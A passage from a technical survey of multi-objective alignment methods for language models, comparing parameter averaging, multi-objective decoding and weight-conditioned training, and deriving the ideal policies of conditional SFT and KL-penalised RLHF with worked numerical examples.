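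As Lee and colleagues describe it, *Bone Soups* (2025) instead trains every expert on both objectives, using skewed reward weights such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and then computes averaging coefficients that account for the skew. The skew has to be chosen carefully, because at (0.5, 0.5) the two experts would have the same training objective, leaving nothing to interpolate. Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed at some settings, including 0.6, which they say the original paper recommends. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and they omitted the *Bone Soups* extrapolation step because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped the training set.

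Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, keeps the experts separate and combines their predictions for each token. With the standard KL penalty, it picks the next token $s$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i},$$

which amounts to taking a weighted average of the experts' log-probabilities. Suppose a harmlessness expert gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.75, "Sure" 0.05 and "Hunting" 0.20 as the first word of an answer, and a helpfulness expert gives 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. At equal weights, "Hunting" scores 0.20 and the other two about 0.19, so the word that neither expert ranks first narrowly wins. With weights of 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness, "Sorry" wins easily.

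This rule assumes that the experts share a tokenizer, a reference model and the same kind of KL penalty, and that each is the optimal policy for its own reward under that penalty. Real experts are only approximately optimal, and Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss by $2e^{C}\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the largest error in any expert's log-probabilities and $C$ limits how far the experts are from the reference model. The bound covers whole responses, so choosing one token at a time adds another approximation.

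The experts can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, which is not possible with parameter averaging. But every expert has to run for every token.

In dialogue experiments, multi-objective decoding, which mixes the predictions of PPO experts, beat averaging their parameters on all three pairs of rewards. With three equally weighted objectives, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. It fell behind scalarised RLHF when balancing harmlessness and humour. With a weight of 5 on a helpfulness expert and −4 on a safety expert, multi-objective decoding still produced fluent, harmful text, while the averaged network repeated the word "Start".

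#### When finished experts are not enough

Both ways of combining experts can miss a compromise that neither expert would choose. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one prompt and three possible responses, whose reward vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). With equal weights, the third response is best, with a weighted reward of 0.75 against 0.5 for each of the others. But an expert trained only on the first reward always gives the first response, and an expert trained only on the second always gives the second. Mixing their predictions can't produce the third response because both experts give it zero probability. Rewarded Soups also failed on this example when Wang and colleagues tested it.

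Adding a KL penalty to this example changes the result. The optimal policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the reference model finds all three responses equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, each expert still gives the compromise a probability of about 8%. Multiplying the experts' probabilities at equal weights and rescaling raises it to 86%. Shi and colleagues prove that some penalty of this kind is necessary, because without one, any rule that combines only the finished policies can fail badly on some set of rewards. The KL penalty therefore also stops each expert from discarding the responses that only the other objective would favour.

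Wang and colleagues compared Rewarded Soups with joint training on three summarisation rewards, using the same total number of training steps. Rewarded Soups did better when all the weight was on one reward, as expected, since each of its experts is trained on a single reward. Jointly training a full set of parameters for each reward did better at every mixed weighting. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern after replacing the usual RL experts with ones trained on preference pairs. The averaged models covered a very wide front but did worse in the middle of it than a jointly trained policy.

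### Training one policy on many weight vectors

A weight-conditioned RL policy receives the weights as input and trains on many of them. Its objective averages the scalarised one over a distribution $p$ of weight vectors:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\mathbf{w})}\left[\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

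Most of these methods draw $\mathbf{w}$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one. In its symmetric form, a single parameter $\alpha$ controls the spread. For two objectives, $\alpha = 1$ makes every split equally likely, so one weight exceeds 0.8 in 40% of draws. This happens in 59% of draws at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 4% at $\alpha = 5$.

The table includes the methods of Wang and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues, as well as Panacea (2024). It also includes Multi-Objective Control, which He, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *One Model for All*.

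| Method | Where the weights enter | Loss | How training draws weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Language Policy (CLP) | Average of several parameter copies | Policy gradient | Dirichlet, uniform by default |
| Panacea | Singular values in adapter layers | Expected weighted reward | Uniform, with extra weight on single objectives |
| MO-ODPO | Text before the prompt | Preference loss on sampled pairs | Dirichlet, $\alpha$ tuned for each task |
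| Multi-Objective Control | Marked numbers before the prompt | PPO with an added penalty | Fixed list of eleven vectors |
| MAESTRO | Text before the prompt | PPO | Dirichlet, updated during training |

#### CLP and Panacea: weights in the parameters

Like Rewarded Soups, CLP averages parameters, but it also trains the averaged models. It keeps a separate copy of some or all parameters for each reward. At each training step, it draws a weight vector, averages the copies using those weights, and generates responses with the resulting model. It then updates the copies with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO refines. Each copy's gradient is proportional to its weight, so at (0.8, 0.2) the first copy receives a gradient four times as large as the second.

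CLP has three versions. Full CLP copies every parameter, attention CLP copies only the attention layers, and logit CLP copies only the last layer. Wang and colleagues found attention CLP nearly as steerable as full CLP, and with three rewards it performed about as well with a fifth of the memory overhead. CLP can also take the strength of the KL penalty as an input, by mixing in the reference model's parameters, so a user can choose how far to move from the reference model. Gupta and colleagues object to the computation CLP needs in deployment, because a service whose users all have different reward weights would have to average parameters separately for each user.

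Panacea builds on low-rank adapters, which freeze a model's original matrices and add a small trainable correction to each. According to Lee and colleagues, it writes this correction as a singular value decomposition and inserts the user's weights for the objectives as singular values, which scale its components. A larger weight therefore amplifies the components tied to that objective. Wang and colleagues regard Panacea as a special case of CLP.

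#### MO-ODPO: a preference loss on the model's own samples

MO-ODPO, the method of Gupta and colleagues, puts the weights in a short text before the prompt, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The policy writes two responses to this combined prompt $x'$. The reward models score them against the original prompt, without the weights, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes $y_+$ and the other $y_-$. The loss is that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses:

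$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x')} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x')}\right).$$

Suppose the two responses score (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9) on helpfulness and harmlessness. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the first has the higher weighted score, 0.62 to 0.34. With weights of (0.2, 0.8), the second does, 0.76 to 0.38. The same pair therefore trains the model in opposite directions depending on the weights in the prefix, which teaches the model to follow them. If one response is better on both rewards, it is preferred at every weighting, so the pair doesn't teach the model to respond to the weights.

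The scale of the rewards affects which response wins, even though the size of the win doesn't enter the loss. If helpfulness ranged over ten points and harmlessness over one, helpfulness would determine nearly every label. Gupta and colleagues therefore rescale each reward to roughly 0 to 1.

#### Multi-Objective Control: weights that double as targets

He and colleagues give the policy marked numbers before the prompt and train it with PPO on the weighted sum. They add a penalty on the gap between the average reward vector and the weight vector itself:

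$$\max\Big(0,\; \text{MSE}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}(x,y)],\, \mathbf{w}\big) - \phi\Big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference and $\phi$ is a tolerance. Their reason is that a weighted sum alone can let one objective take over. In a small game where an agent either fishes or gathers wood, policies trained on weighted sums mostly favoured one activity, while the outcomes under Multi-Objective Control stayed close to the requested proportions.

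At each step, the method sets the balance between the weighted sum and the penalty by finding the shortest weighted average of their two gradients. If this average isn't zero, a small move along it improves both terms. Computing separate gradients for a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so He and colleagues use an approximation based on PPO's advantage estimates (how much better a response did than expected), which let them train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

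The penalty makes the weights also act as targets for the average rewards, much like the target scores of conditional SFT. Weights of (0.7, 0.3), for example, set targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Averages above the targets receive the same penalty as averages equally far below them, so (1.7, 1.3) is penalised as much as (−0.3, −0.7). Only the weighted-sum term is higher for the first pair. The method's behaviour therefore depends on the units of the rewards as well as their relative importance.

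#### MAESTRO: adapting the weights during training

With a fixed distribution of weights, a policy can raise its average by doing well on common weights and neglecting rare ones. MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, tries to prevent this with an adversary that moves the distribution toward weights where the policy scores poorly. The prompt begins with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Training starts from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, with one parameter per objective, and repeats these steps:

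1. Draw eight prompts, give each a weight vector from the current distribution, and have the policy respond.
2. Score the responses with every reward model, and convert each score to a smoothed rank within the batch, from 0 to 1.
3. Combine each response's ranks using its weights. Adjust the Dirichlet parameters so that weight vectors with low results become more likely.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution, and have the policy respond again.
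5. Estimate a separate advantage for each objective, combine the advantages using the weights, and update the policy with PPO.

The ranks in step 2 affect only the adversary, while the policy trains on the raw rewards. In step 3, a poor result at (0.5, 0.5) raises both Dirichlet parameters from their starting values, which concentrates later draws near the middle. A poor result at (0.95, 0.05) raises the first parameter and lowers the second, which shifts the draws toward the first objective.

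Low scores are an imperfect sign of poor training, however. On the front (0, 4), (3, 3), (4, 0), the best possible weighted score is 4 when all the weight is on one objective and 3 when the weights are equal, so even a perfect policy scores lower in the middle. An adversary that looks for low scores will tend to move there whether or not the policy can still improve. Lee and colleagues found much lower weighted scores near the centre than at the extremes, and they took this to mean that the adversary was finding the real conflicts. Measuring how far the policy falls short of its best possible score would be more direct, but it requires knowing that score at every weighting. Lee and colleagues also say that their update is a heuristic and not an exact gradient of their worst-case objective, so the support for it is experimental.

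### Conditioning and learning are separate choices

A language model can learn by imitating selected responses or by increasing the reward of its own responses. With either method, the model may or may not receive scores or weights as input during training. Comparisons between conditional SFT and RLHF often confuse the choice of method with the choice of whether to provide these inputs.

| | Learns by imitation | Learns by raising reward |
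|---|---|---|
| **Scores or weights are an input in training** | SteerLM, Rewards-in-Context, Controllable Preference Optimization (first stage) | CLP, Panacea, MO-ODPO, Multi-Objective Control, MAESTRO, Controllable Preference Optimization (second stage) |
| **No such input** | Ordinary SFT, ParetoHqD | Scalarised RLHF, Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, multi-objective decoding |

The early single-score systems, from Reward-Conditioned Policies to Quark, belong with SteerLM on the imitation side. Rewards-in-Context also belongs there, even though its online stage uses the model's own responses, because it trains the model to reproduce the responses it keeps and never directly lowers the probability of a bad one. MO-ODPO and the second stage of Controllable Preference Optimization belong on the RLHF side because they make the better response of a pair more likely relative to the worse one, though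 they are less clear-cut cases, since no reward appears in their losses. Multi-objective decoding can also combine experts trained by SFT, but its optimality argument is for experts trained with rewards.

Rewards-in-Context and scalarised RLHF differ in both their training signal and their number of models, since scalarised RLHF trains a separate model for each weight vector. If scalarised RLHF performs better, either difference could be the reason. Comparing Rewards-in-Context with MAESTRO or Multi-Objective Control comes closer to isolating the training signal, but the inputs still differ. A target score specifies a result, while a weight specifies only a priority, so a weight-conditioned policy doesn't need a rule for turning priorities into attainable scores.

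Comparisons within the right-hand column measure how much worse one shared policy does than policies trained separately for each weight vector. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded scalarised RLHF on the dialogue tasks, using 8.95 GPU hours rather than 102. Rewarded Soups took 18.53 hours and Panacea 20.37. It is a little surprising that a shared policy can do better, because a dedicated policy could in principle copy whatever the shared policy does at its weight vector. Where the shared policy scores higher, the dedicated runs must have stopped short of their optimum, so scalarised RLHF as researchers run it falls below its theoretical ideal.

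### Prompt conditioning against parameter conditioning

Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters where the reward weights enter the model. They trained T5 models to summarise news articles using two or three rewards: word overlap with a human summary, factual support in the article, and a learned quality score. Their prompt-conditioned baseline used the same training objective as CLP. Its prefix repeated each weight five times because repetition helped the model attend to it.

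Both approaches mostly beat Rewarded Soups on the rewards, but the prompted model responded much less to changes in the weights. For an article about a disc jockey, it wrote the same summary whether factual support had a weight of 0.8 or 0.2. Full CLP's summary first mentioned only an unnamed "radio DJ", then added a station and a name as the weight on word overlap rose, though it misnamed Dave Cash as "Kenny Cash". When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared summaries for conciseness and quality, full CLP's win rate was 11.6 percentage points higher than the prompted model's, and attention CLP's was 16.5 points higher.

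Training time and model size explain some of the difference. Full and attention CLP were steerable after 10,000 steps, while prompting became somewhat steerable only at 60,000 and was still behind at 90,000. On one pair of rewards, the prompted front collapsed to a point with a 60-million-parameter model but spread out much further with 770 million parameters. This makes sense because parameter averaging changes the model as soon as the copies differ, whereas a prompted model has to learn what the numbers in its prompt mean. Adding the prompt to full CLP helped slightly on one pair of rewards and made little difference on another.

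Logit CLP also conditions the parameters on the objective weights, but its front was often as narrow as the prompted model's, and in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model it collapsed to a small region. Parameter conditioning works well only if the objective weights can affect enough of the network.

MAESTRO suggests that prompting can work in larger models. Before reinforcement learning, changing the objectives' weights in the prompt barely changed Llama-2 7B's answers. After training with MAESTRO, it moved the rewards across a range four to five times as wide, even for a pair of objectives that the model hadn't trained on. Removing the objectives' descriptions from the prompt narrowed the range at the extremes, especially for humour against helpfulness. So the wording of the prompt helps, but most of the steerability comes from training.

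### Which weights to train on

Prompt-conditioned policies are also sensitive to the distribution of objective weights used in training. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on HH-RLHF without its adversary, using three fixed Dirichlet distributions with $\alpha$ of 0.5, 1 and 5. The $\alpha = 5$ setting, which concentrates on balanced weights, was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness. It was the worst for humour against helpfulness, where it collapsed the Pareto front, while $\alpha = 0.5$ recovered it. The adversarial version matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest advantage for harmlessness against helpfulness and a large one for humour against helpfulness.

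Gupta and colleagues found a similar reversal with a different loss and different models. On helpfulness against harmlessness, a low $\alpha$ produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, and the best value was 1.0. On summarisation, the best value was 0.7, because a high $\alpha$ kept all responses near one point of the front.

The strength of the conflict between objectives may explain these results. Harmlessness and helpfulness rank responses in nearly opposite orders, so a model easily learns the two extremes and needs more training on the compromises between them. When the conflict is weaker, the same response often scores highest at all the intermediate weights, so the model can learn to change its answer only from training at extreme weights. This explanation fits all four results, but neither group tested it.

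In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that favouring extreme weights made the policies more steerable but sometimes slightly lowered their rewards. They also found that CLP was much less sensitive to the distribution of weights than prompting was.

#### A failed reproduction of MO-ODPO

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on Llama-2 7B and had to write their own implementation. They varied the learning rate, the Dirichlet parameter and the KL coefficient, and rescaled the rewards as Gupta and colleagues had done. The fronts still stayed collapsed, although they advanced slightly over four epochs of training.

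Lee and colleagues trace this collapse to the preference loss. If the starting model rarely produces pairs in which each response is better on a different objective, changing the objectives' weights rarely changes which response is labeled as preferred. They also note that the original experiments trained longer and fully fine-tuned a larger PaLM 2 model, while they trained low-rank adapters. They conclude that the result depends mainly on how steerable the starting model is, and they attribute the collapse to their setting rather than to the method.

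Their measurements make the first part of this explanation doubtful. On BeaverTails, where they ran the reproduction, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers disagreed on 74% of response pairs from the SFT model. If that also holds for two responses to the same prompt, some choice of weights would reverse the label in about three quarters of cases. The other differences would then be more likely causes. The preference loss ignores the size of the reward gap, and adapters may learn to use the prefix more slowly than full fine-tuning does. Training time matters too, since Gupta and colleagues saw only a small spread on summarisation after one epoch and a much larger one with further training.

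In their own experiments, Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO, which uses the preference loss, produced a better and more easily steered front than a policy with the same kind of prefix trained with REINFORCE. On Llama-2 7B, however, the method whose results spread out was MAESTRO, which uses PPO and raw rewards. The better loss for a weight-conditioned policy therefore seems to depend on the model and the training setup.

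## What each method would produce if training were perfect

Suppose the training data were unlimited, the network could represent any distribution over responses, and the optimiser always found the best solution. Conditional SFT and RLHF would still produce different policies, because their losses have different optima. Each optimum has a short formula, and comparing the formulas shows which differences between the methods better training could not remove.

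### The ideal for conditional SFT

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of responses in the training data and $\mathbf{c}$ a vector of target scores. For each prompt and score vector in the data, the loss is a cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x,\mathbf{c}) \log \pi(y \mid x,\mathbf{c}) = H\big(p(\cdot \mid x,\mathbf{c})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x,\mathbf{c}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x,\mathbf{c})\big).$$

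The entropy $H$ depends only on the data, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{cond}}(y \mid x,\mathbf{c}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[\mathbf{r}(x,y)=\mathbf{c}]}{P(\mathbf{c} \mid x)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $P(\mathbf{c} \mid x)$ is the share of responses to $x$ that have the scores $\mathbf{c}$. Responses with any other scores disappear, and the rest keep their relative frequencies.

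The formula uses the scores only as labels, so the ideal model would match requests just as well if an arbitrary code word replaced each score. The formula doesn't treat 9 as better than 8, so the preference for high scores comes entirely from the person who writes the prompt.

### The ideal for RLHF

For one prompt, scalarised RLHF maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. To find the maximum, define

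$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r} = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

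Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for a single reward and notes that the result was already well known.

Perfectly trained RLHF would multiply each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's weighted reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's weighted reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The trained model could produce every response that the reference model could, and no others.

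The exponential comes from the choice of KL divergence as the penalty. Shi and colleagues derive the optimum for a wider family of penalties, where another increasing function takes its place. The KL case also explains why multiplying experts' probabilities works in their decoding method. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}/\beta} = \prod_i\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}\big)^{w_i},$$

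and each factor on the right is, up to a constant, the ideal policy for a single reward.

### A constraint on every response or on the average

Trained perfectly, each method would produce the distribution closest to its starting distribution, measured by KL divergence, that satisfies some constraint. A constraint can apply to each text separately or only to the collection of texts, and *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) covers both kinds with one theorem. In the paper's example, every text a model writes must be about sports, and half of the texts must mention a female character.

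Conditional SFT imposes its target on each response. Let $q$ be any distribution over responses that all have the scores $\mathbf{c}$. On those responses, $p(y \mid x)$ equals $P(\mathbf{c} \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{cond}}(y \mid x,\mathbf{c})$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{cond}}) + \log\frac{1}{P(\mathbf{c} \mid x)}.$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q = \pi_{\text{cond}}$. When it is zero, the distance from the data depends only on how rare the requested scores are. If one response in twenty has them, the distance is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

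RLHF constrains the average. Let $m$ be the average weighted reward of $\pi^*$, and let $q$ be another policy whose average is at least $m$. Since $\pi^*$ maximises the penalised objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le m - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The left-hand reward is at least $m$, so the KL divergence of $q$ can't be smaller than that of $\pi^*$. Khalifa and colleagues prove a stronger result. If the constraints fix the average of each reward separately, the closest distribution generally has the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\sum_i \lambda_i r_i}$ up to a constant factor, with one $\lambda_i$ per reward. Setting $\lambda_i = w_i/\beta$ gives RLHF's ideal. Choosing the weights and $\beta$ therefore amounts to choosing an average for each reward, although the user doesn't know these averages until someone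 measures them.

The two starting distributions can differ. Conditional SFT stays close to its training data, and RLHF stays close to its reference model. The distributions are the same when the reference model is an SFT model that fits the same data perfectly, as assumed in the examples below.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets RLHF as a kind of conditioning too. The reference model is the prior, and the evidence is an observation that the response is "optimal". For several rewards, let $R$ be a response's weighted reward and $R_{\max}$ the highest available for the prompt. Suppose a response counts as optimal with probability $e^{(R-R_{\max})/\beta}$. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior by this probability and rescaling gives $\pi^*$.

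Either method's ideal distribution can be sampled by drawing responses from the starting distribution until one is kept. For RLHF, each response is kept with probability $e^{(R-R_{\max})/\beta}$. For conditional SFT, the probability is 1 if the response's scores match the request and 0 otherwise. RLHF's exponential is a product with one factor per objective, so a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another, whereas conditional SFT rejects a response that misses the requested score on any objective.

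As $\beta$ falls, the test becomes stricter, until only responses with the highest weighted reward pass. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong. With no penalty, the ideal policy always gives the single best response, if there is one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that even perfect exploration and a perfectly accurate reward would not prevent it. In the limit, then, RLHF also conditions on the score, but only on the weighted sum being as high as possible, so the user can't ask for a particular combination of scores.

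### Four possible responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, scored for harmlessness and helpfulness. Response A is a refusal, B is a complete answer with unsafe advice, C is a careful answer that scores fairly well on both, and D is neither safe nor useful. The user asks the conditional model for a score of 0.7 on each objective and gives the two objectives equal weight in RLHF.

| | Rewards | Start | Conditioned on (0.7, 0.7) | RLHF, $\beta = 0.1$ | RLHF, $\beta = 0.05$ |
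|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.002 | < 0.001 |
| Average of each reward | | 0.335 | 0.700 | 0.575 | 0.664 |
| KL from start (nats) | | 0 | 3.00 | 0.78 | 2.08 |

For the RLHF columns, the weighted rewards of A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multipliers are $e^5 \approx 148$ for A and B, $e^7 \approx 1{,}097$ for C, and 1 for D. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 44.5, 44.5, 54.8 and 0.35, and dividing each result by their sum, 144.2, gives the probabilities in the table.

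Conditional SFT has the higher averages in this table, but it has also moved further from the starting model. RLHF can move just as far with a weaker penalty, and at $\beta = 0.02$ it gives C 99.9% of the time. No policy with the same KL divergence has a higher average weighted reward than RLHF's ideal policy. A comparison that fixes $\beta$ and doesn't report the KL divergence is therefore partly a comparison of penalty strengths. Conditional SFT has no equivalent of $\beta$, because the rarity of the requested scores determines how far it moves.

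### When the compromise has a lower weighted reward

The outcome is different if C scores only (0.4, 0.4). Its weighted reward is now 0.4, below the 0.5 of A and B.

| | Start | Conditioned on (0.4, 0.4) | RLHF, $\beta = 0.1$ | Closest policy with an average of (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.35 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
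| Average of each reward | 0.320 | 0.400 | 0.495 | 0.400 |
| KL from start (nats) | 0 | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Conditional SFT still gives C every time. RLHF gives it only 3% of the time, less often than the reference model did, and nearly always gives a refusal or an unsafe answer. Different settings don't help, because C's probability never exceeds about 5.3% for any value of $\beta$, even when the user's weights are equal and A and B together have the least weight.

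The last column shows RLHF's ideal at a $\beta$ of about 0.59, where the average scores match the (0.4, 0.4) requested from the conditional model. Reaching these scores on average takes a KL divergence of 0.06 nats, while reaching them in every response takes 3.0 nats. RLHF's ideal meets the averages mostly by mixing responses with extreme scores.

On a plot of average rewards, RLHF's point at (0.495, 0.495) dominates conditional SFT's point at (0.4, 0.4), although 97% of RLHF's responses score zero on at least one objective. Which policy is better depends on what the user values. RLHF is better for someone who cares only about the total of each reward over many prompts. If each answer must be both safe and useful, a fairer measure is the lower of the two rewards on each response, averaged over responses, which is 0.4 for conditional SFT and about 0.01 for RLHF.

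This result comes from the weighted sum, not from reinforcement learning itself. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ would produce C 74% of the time. Adding a penalty on the average rewards, as Multi-Objective Control does, would not be enough, because an even mixture of A and B averages (0.5, 0.5), which already meets that method's target for equal weights.

### Does a weighted sum miss part of the front?

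The example resembles a standard objection to weighted sums in multi-objective optimisation, which has four premises:

1. Apart from the KL penalty, scalarised RLHF finds the policy with the highest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi)$, where $\mathbf{J}(\pi)$ is the vector of average rewards.
2. On a plot of two rewards, this policy is where a straight line, with a slope fixed by the weights, first touches the set of attainable averages as it moves in from the top right.
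3. The front can bend inward. The line then touches the front on one side of the bend or the other, never inside it.
4. Some policies inside the bend are undominated, so a user could reasonably want one.

It follows that no choice of weights reaches these policies, whereas a conditional SFT user could ask for their scores directly.

The first two premises follow from the definition of a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues call a policy *supported* if it maximises some weighted sum with positive weights, and their guarantee for MAESTRO covers only the supported part of the front.

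The third premise is the weak point. A system that randomly picks one of two policies to answer each prompt can reach any point on the line between their averages if it uses the right probabilities. The attainable averages therefore form a convex set, meaning the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The front of a convex set can't bend inward, so some mixture dominates any policy that seemed to be inside a bend, just as an even mixture of A and B dominates C at (0.4, 0.4).

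Lee and colleagues cite a lemma from the *Panacea* paper for this convexity. *Panacea* also reports convex fronts in experiments with up to ten objectives, as its theory predicts. But these experiments are weak evidence about the full set of attainable averages, because the method trains on weighted sums, and points that maximise weighted sums trace a convex curve even when the full front is not convex.

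Defenders of the objection can answer that the coin toss happens outside the network. A network with fixed weights represents one distribution, and an architecture that can represent each of two distributions may be unable to represent their mixture. Lee and colleagues accept this, calling closure under mixing "an idealization for any single parameterization". To reproduce the coin toss internally, a network has to infer from the words so far which policy it is following. That is easy if one policy begins with "Sorry" and the other with "Sure", but one set of parameters still has to represent both policies.

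In practice, this answer does little to save the objection. Scalarised RLHF already stores a model for each weight vector, so a service can choose between models at random. This is even easier with a weight-conditioned policy, because the service only has to randomise the weights in the prompt. Averaging over thousands of prompts also allows mixing without randomness, because a policy can refuse some prompts and answer others. The objection does show that weighted sums can miss worthwhile individual responses, which a plot of averages can't reveal, but it doesn't show that they miss worthwhile averages.

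Weighted sums also space their solutions unevenly, as the earlier sweep of eleven weight vectors showed. The jumps between solutions can be large where the front is nearly straight. With C at (0.4, 0.4) and $\beta = 0.1$, changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) moves the average rewards from (0.495, 0.495) to about (0.87, 0.12). A stronger KL penalty makes the jump smaller but also lowers the reward somewhat.

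### When the two ideals nearly agree

If both methods start from the same distribution, there is a simple expression for the gap between their ideals. RLHF multiplies all responses with the same scores by the same factor, so it preserves their relative probabilities, as conditioning does. Let $P^*(\mathbf{c})$ be the probability that RLHF's ideal policy gives a response with the scores $\mathbf{c}$. Then

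$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{cond}}\,\|\,\pi^*) = \log\frac{1}{P^*(\mathbf{c})}.$$

When C scores (0.7, 0.7), RLHF produces it with probability 0.38 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.82 at $\beta = 0.05$, so the gaps are 0.97 and 0.20 nats. When C scores (0.4, 0.4), the gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is 3.5 nats. The two perfectly trained models are close only if nearly all of RLHF's responses have the scores requested from the conditional model.

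Long responses can have this property, relative to their length, if each token adds a small amount to the reward. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and each independently earns one point with probability 0.5. Conditioning on a total of 70 selects sequences with exactly 70 points. RLHF with a suitable $\beta$ raises each token's probability of earning a point to 0.7, so about 8.7% of its responses total exactly 70. The gap is 2.4 nats, or 0.024 nats per token. With 10,000 tokens and a target of 7,000, the gap is only 0.0005 nats per token.

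Research on *best-of-N* sampling reaches a similar conclusion. This method draws $N$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, which is roughly like conditioning on a response in the top $1/N$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that chooses each token independently and a reward that adds up over tokens. It limits RLHF to a KL divergence of $\delta$ per token and draws $N = e^{m\delta}$ responses of $m$ tokens each. As the responses get longer, the KL divergence per token between the two methods' output distributions goes to zero.

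The proof first shows that the two methods reach the same average reward per token. It then uses a more general result, which needs no assumption about tokens. If a method stays within RLHF's KL limit and its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of RLHF's, its KL divergence from RLHF's ideal distribution is at most $\varepsilon$ times a constant that depends on the limit. The two distributions must therefore be nearly the same when $\varepsilon$ is small.

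The required number of samples grows very quickly, though. Raising each token's probability of earning a point from 0.5 to 0.7 requires a KL divergence of 0.082 nats per token, so a 100-token response takes about 3,700 samples.

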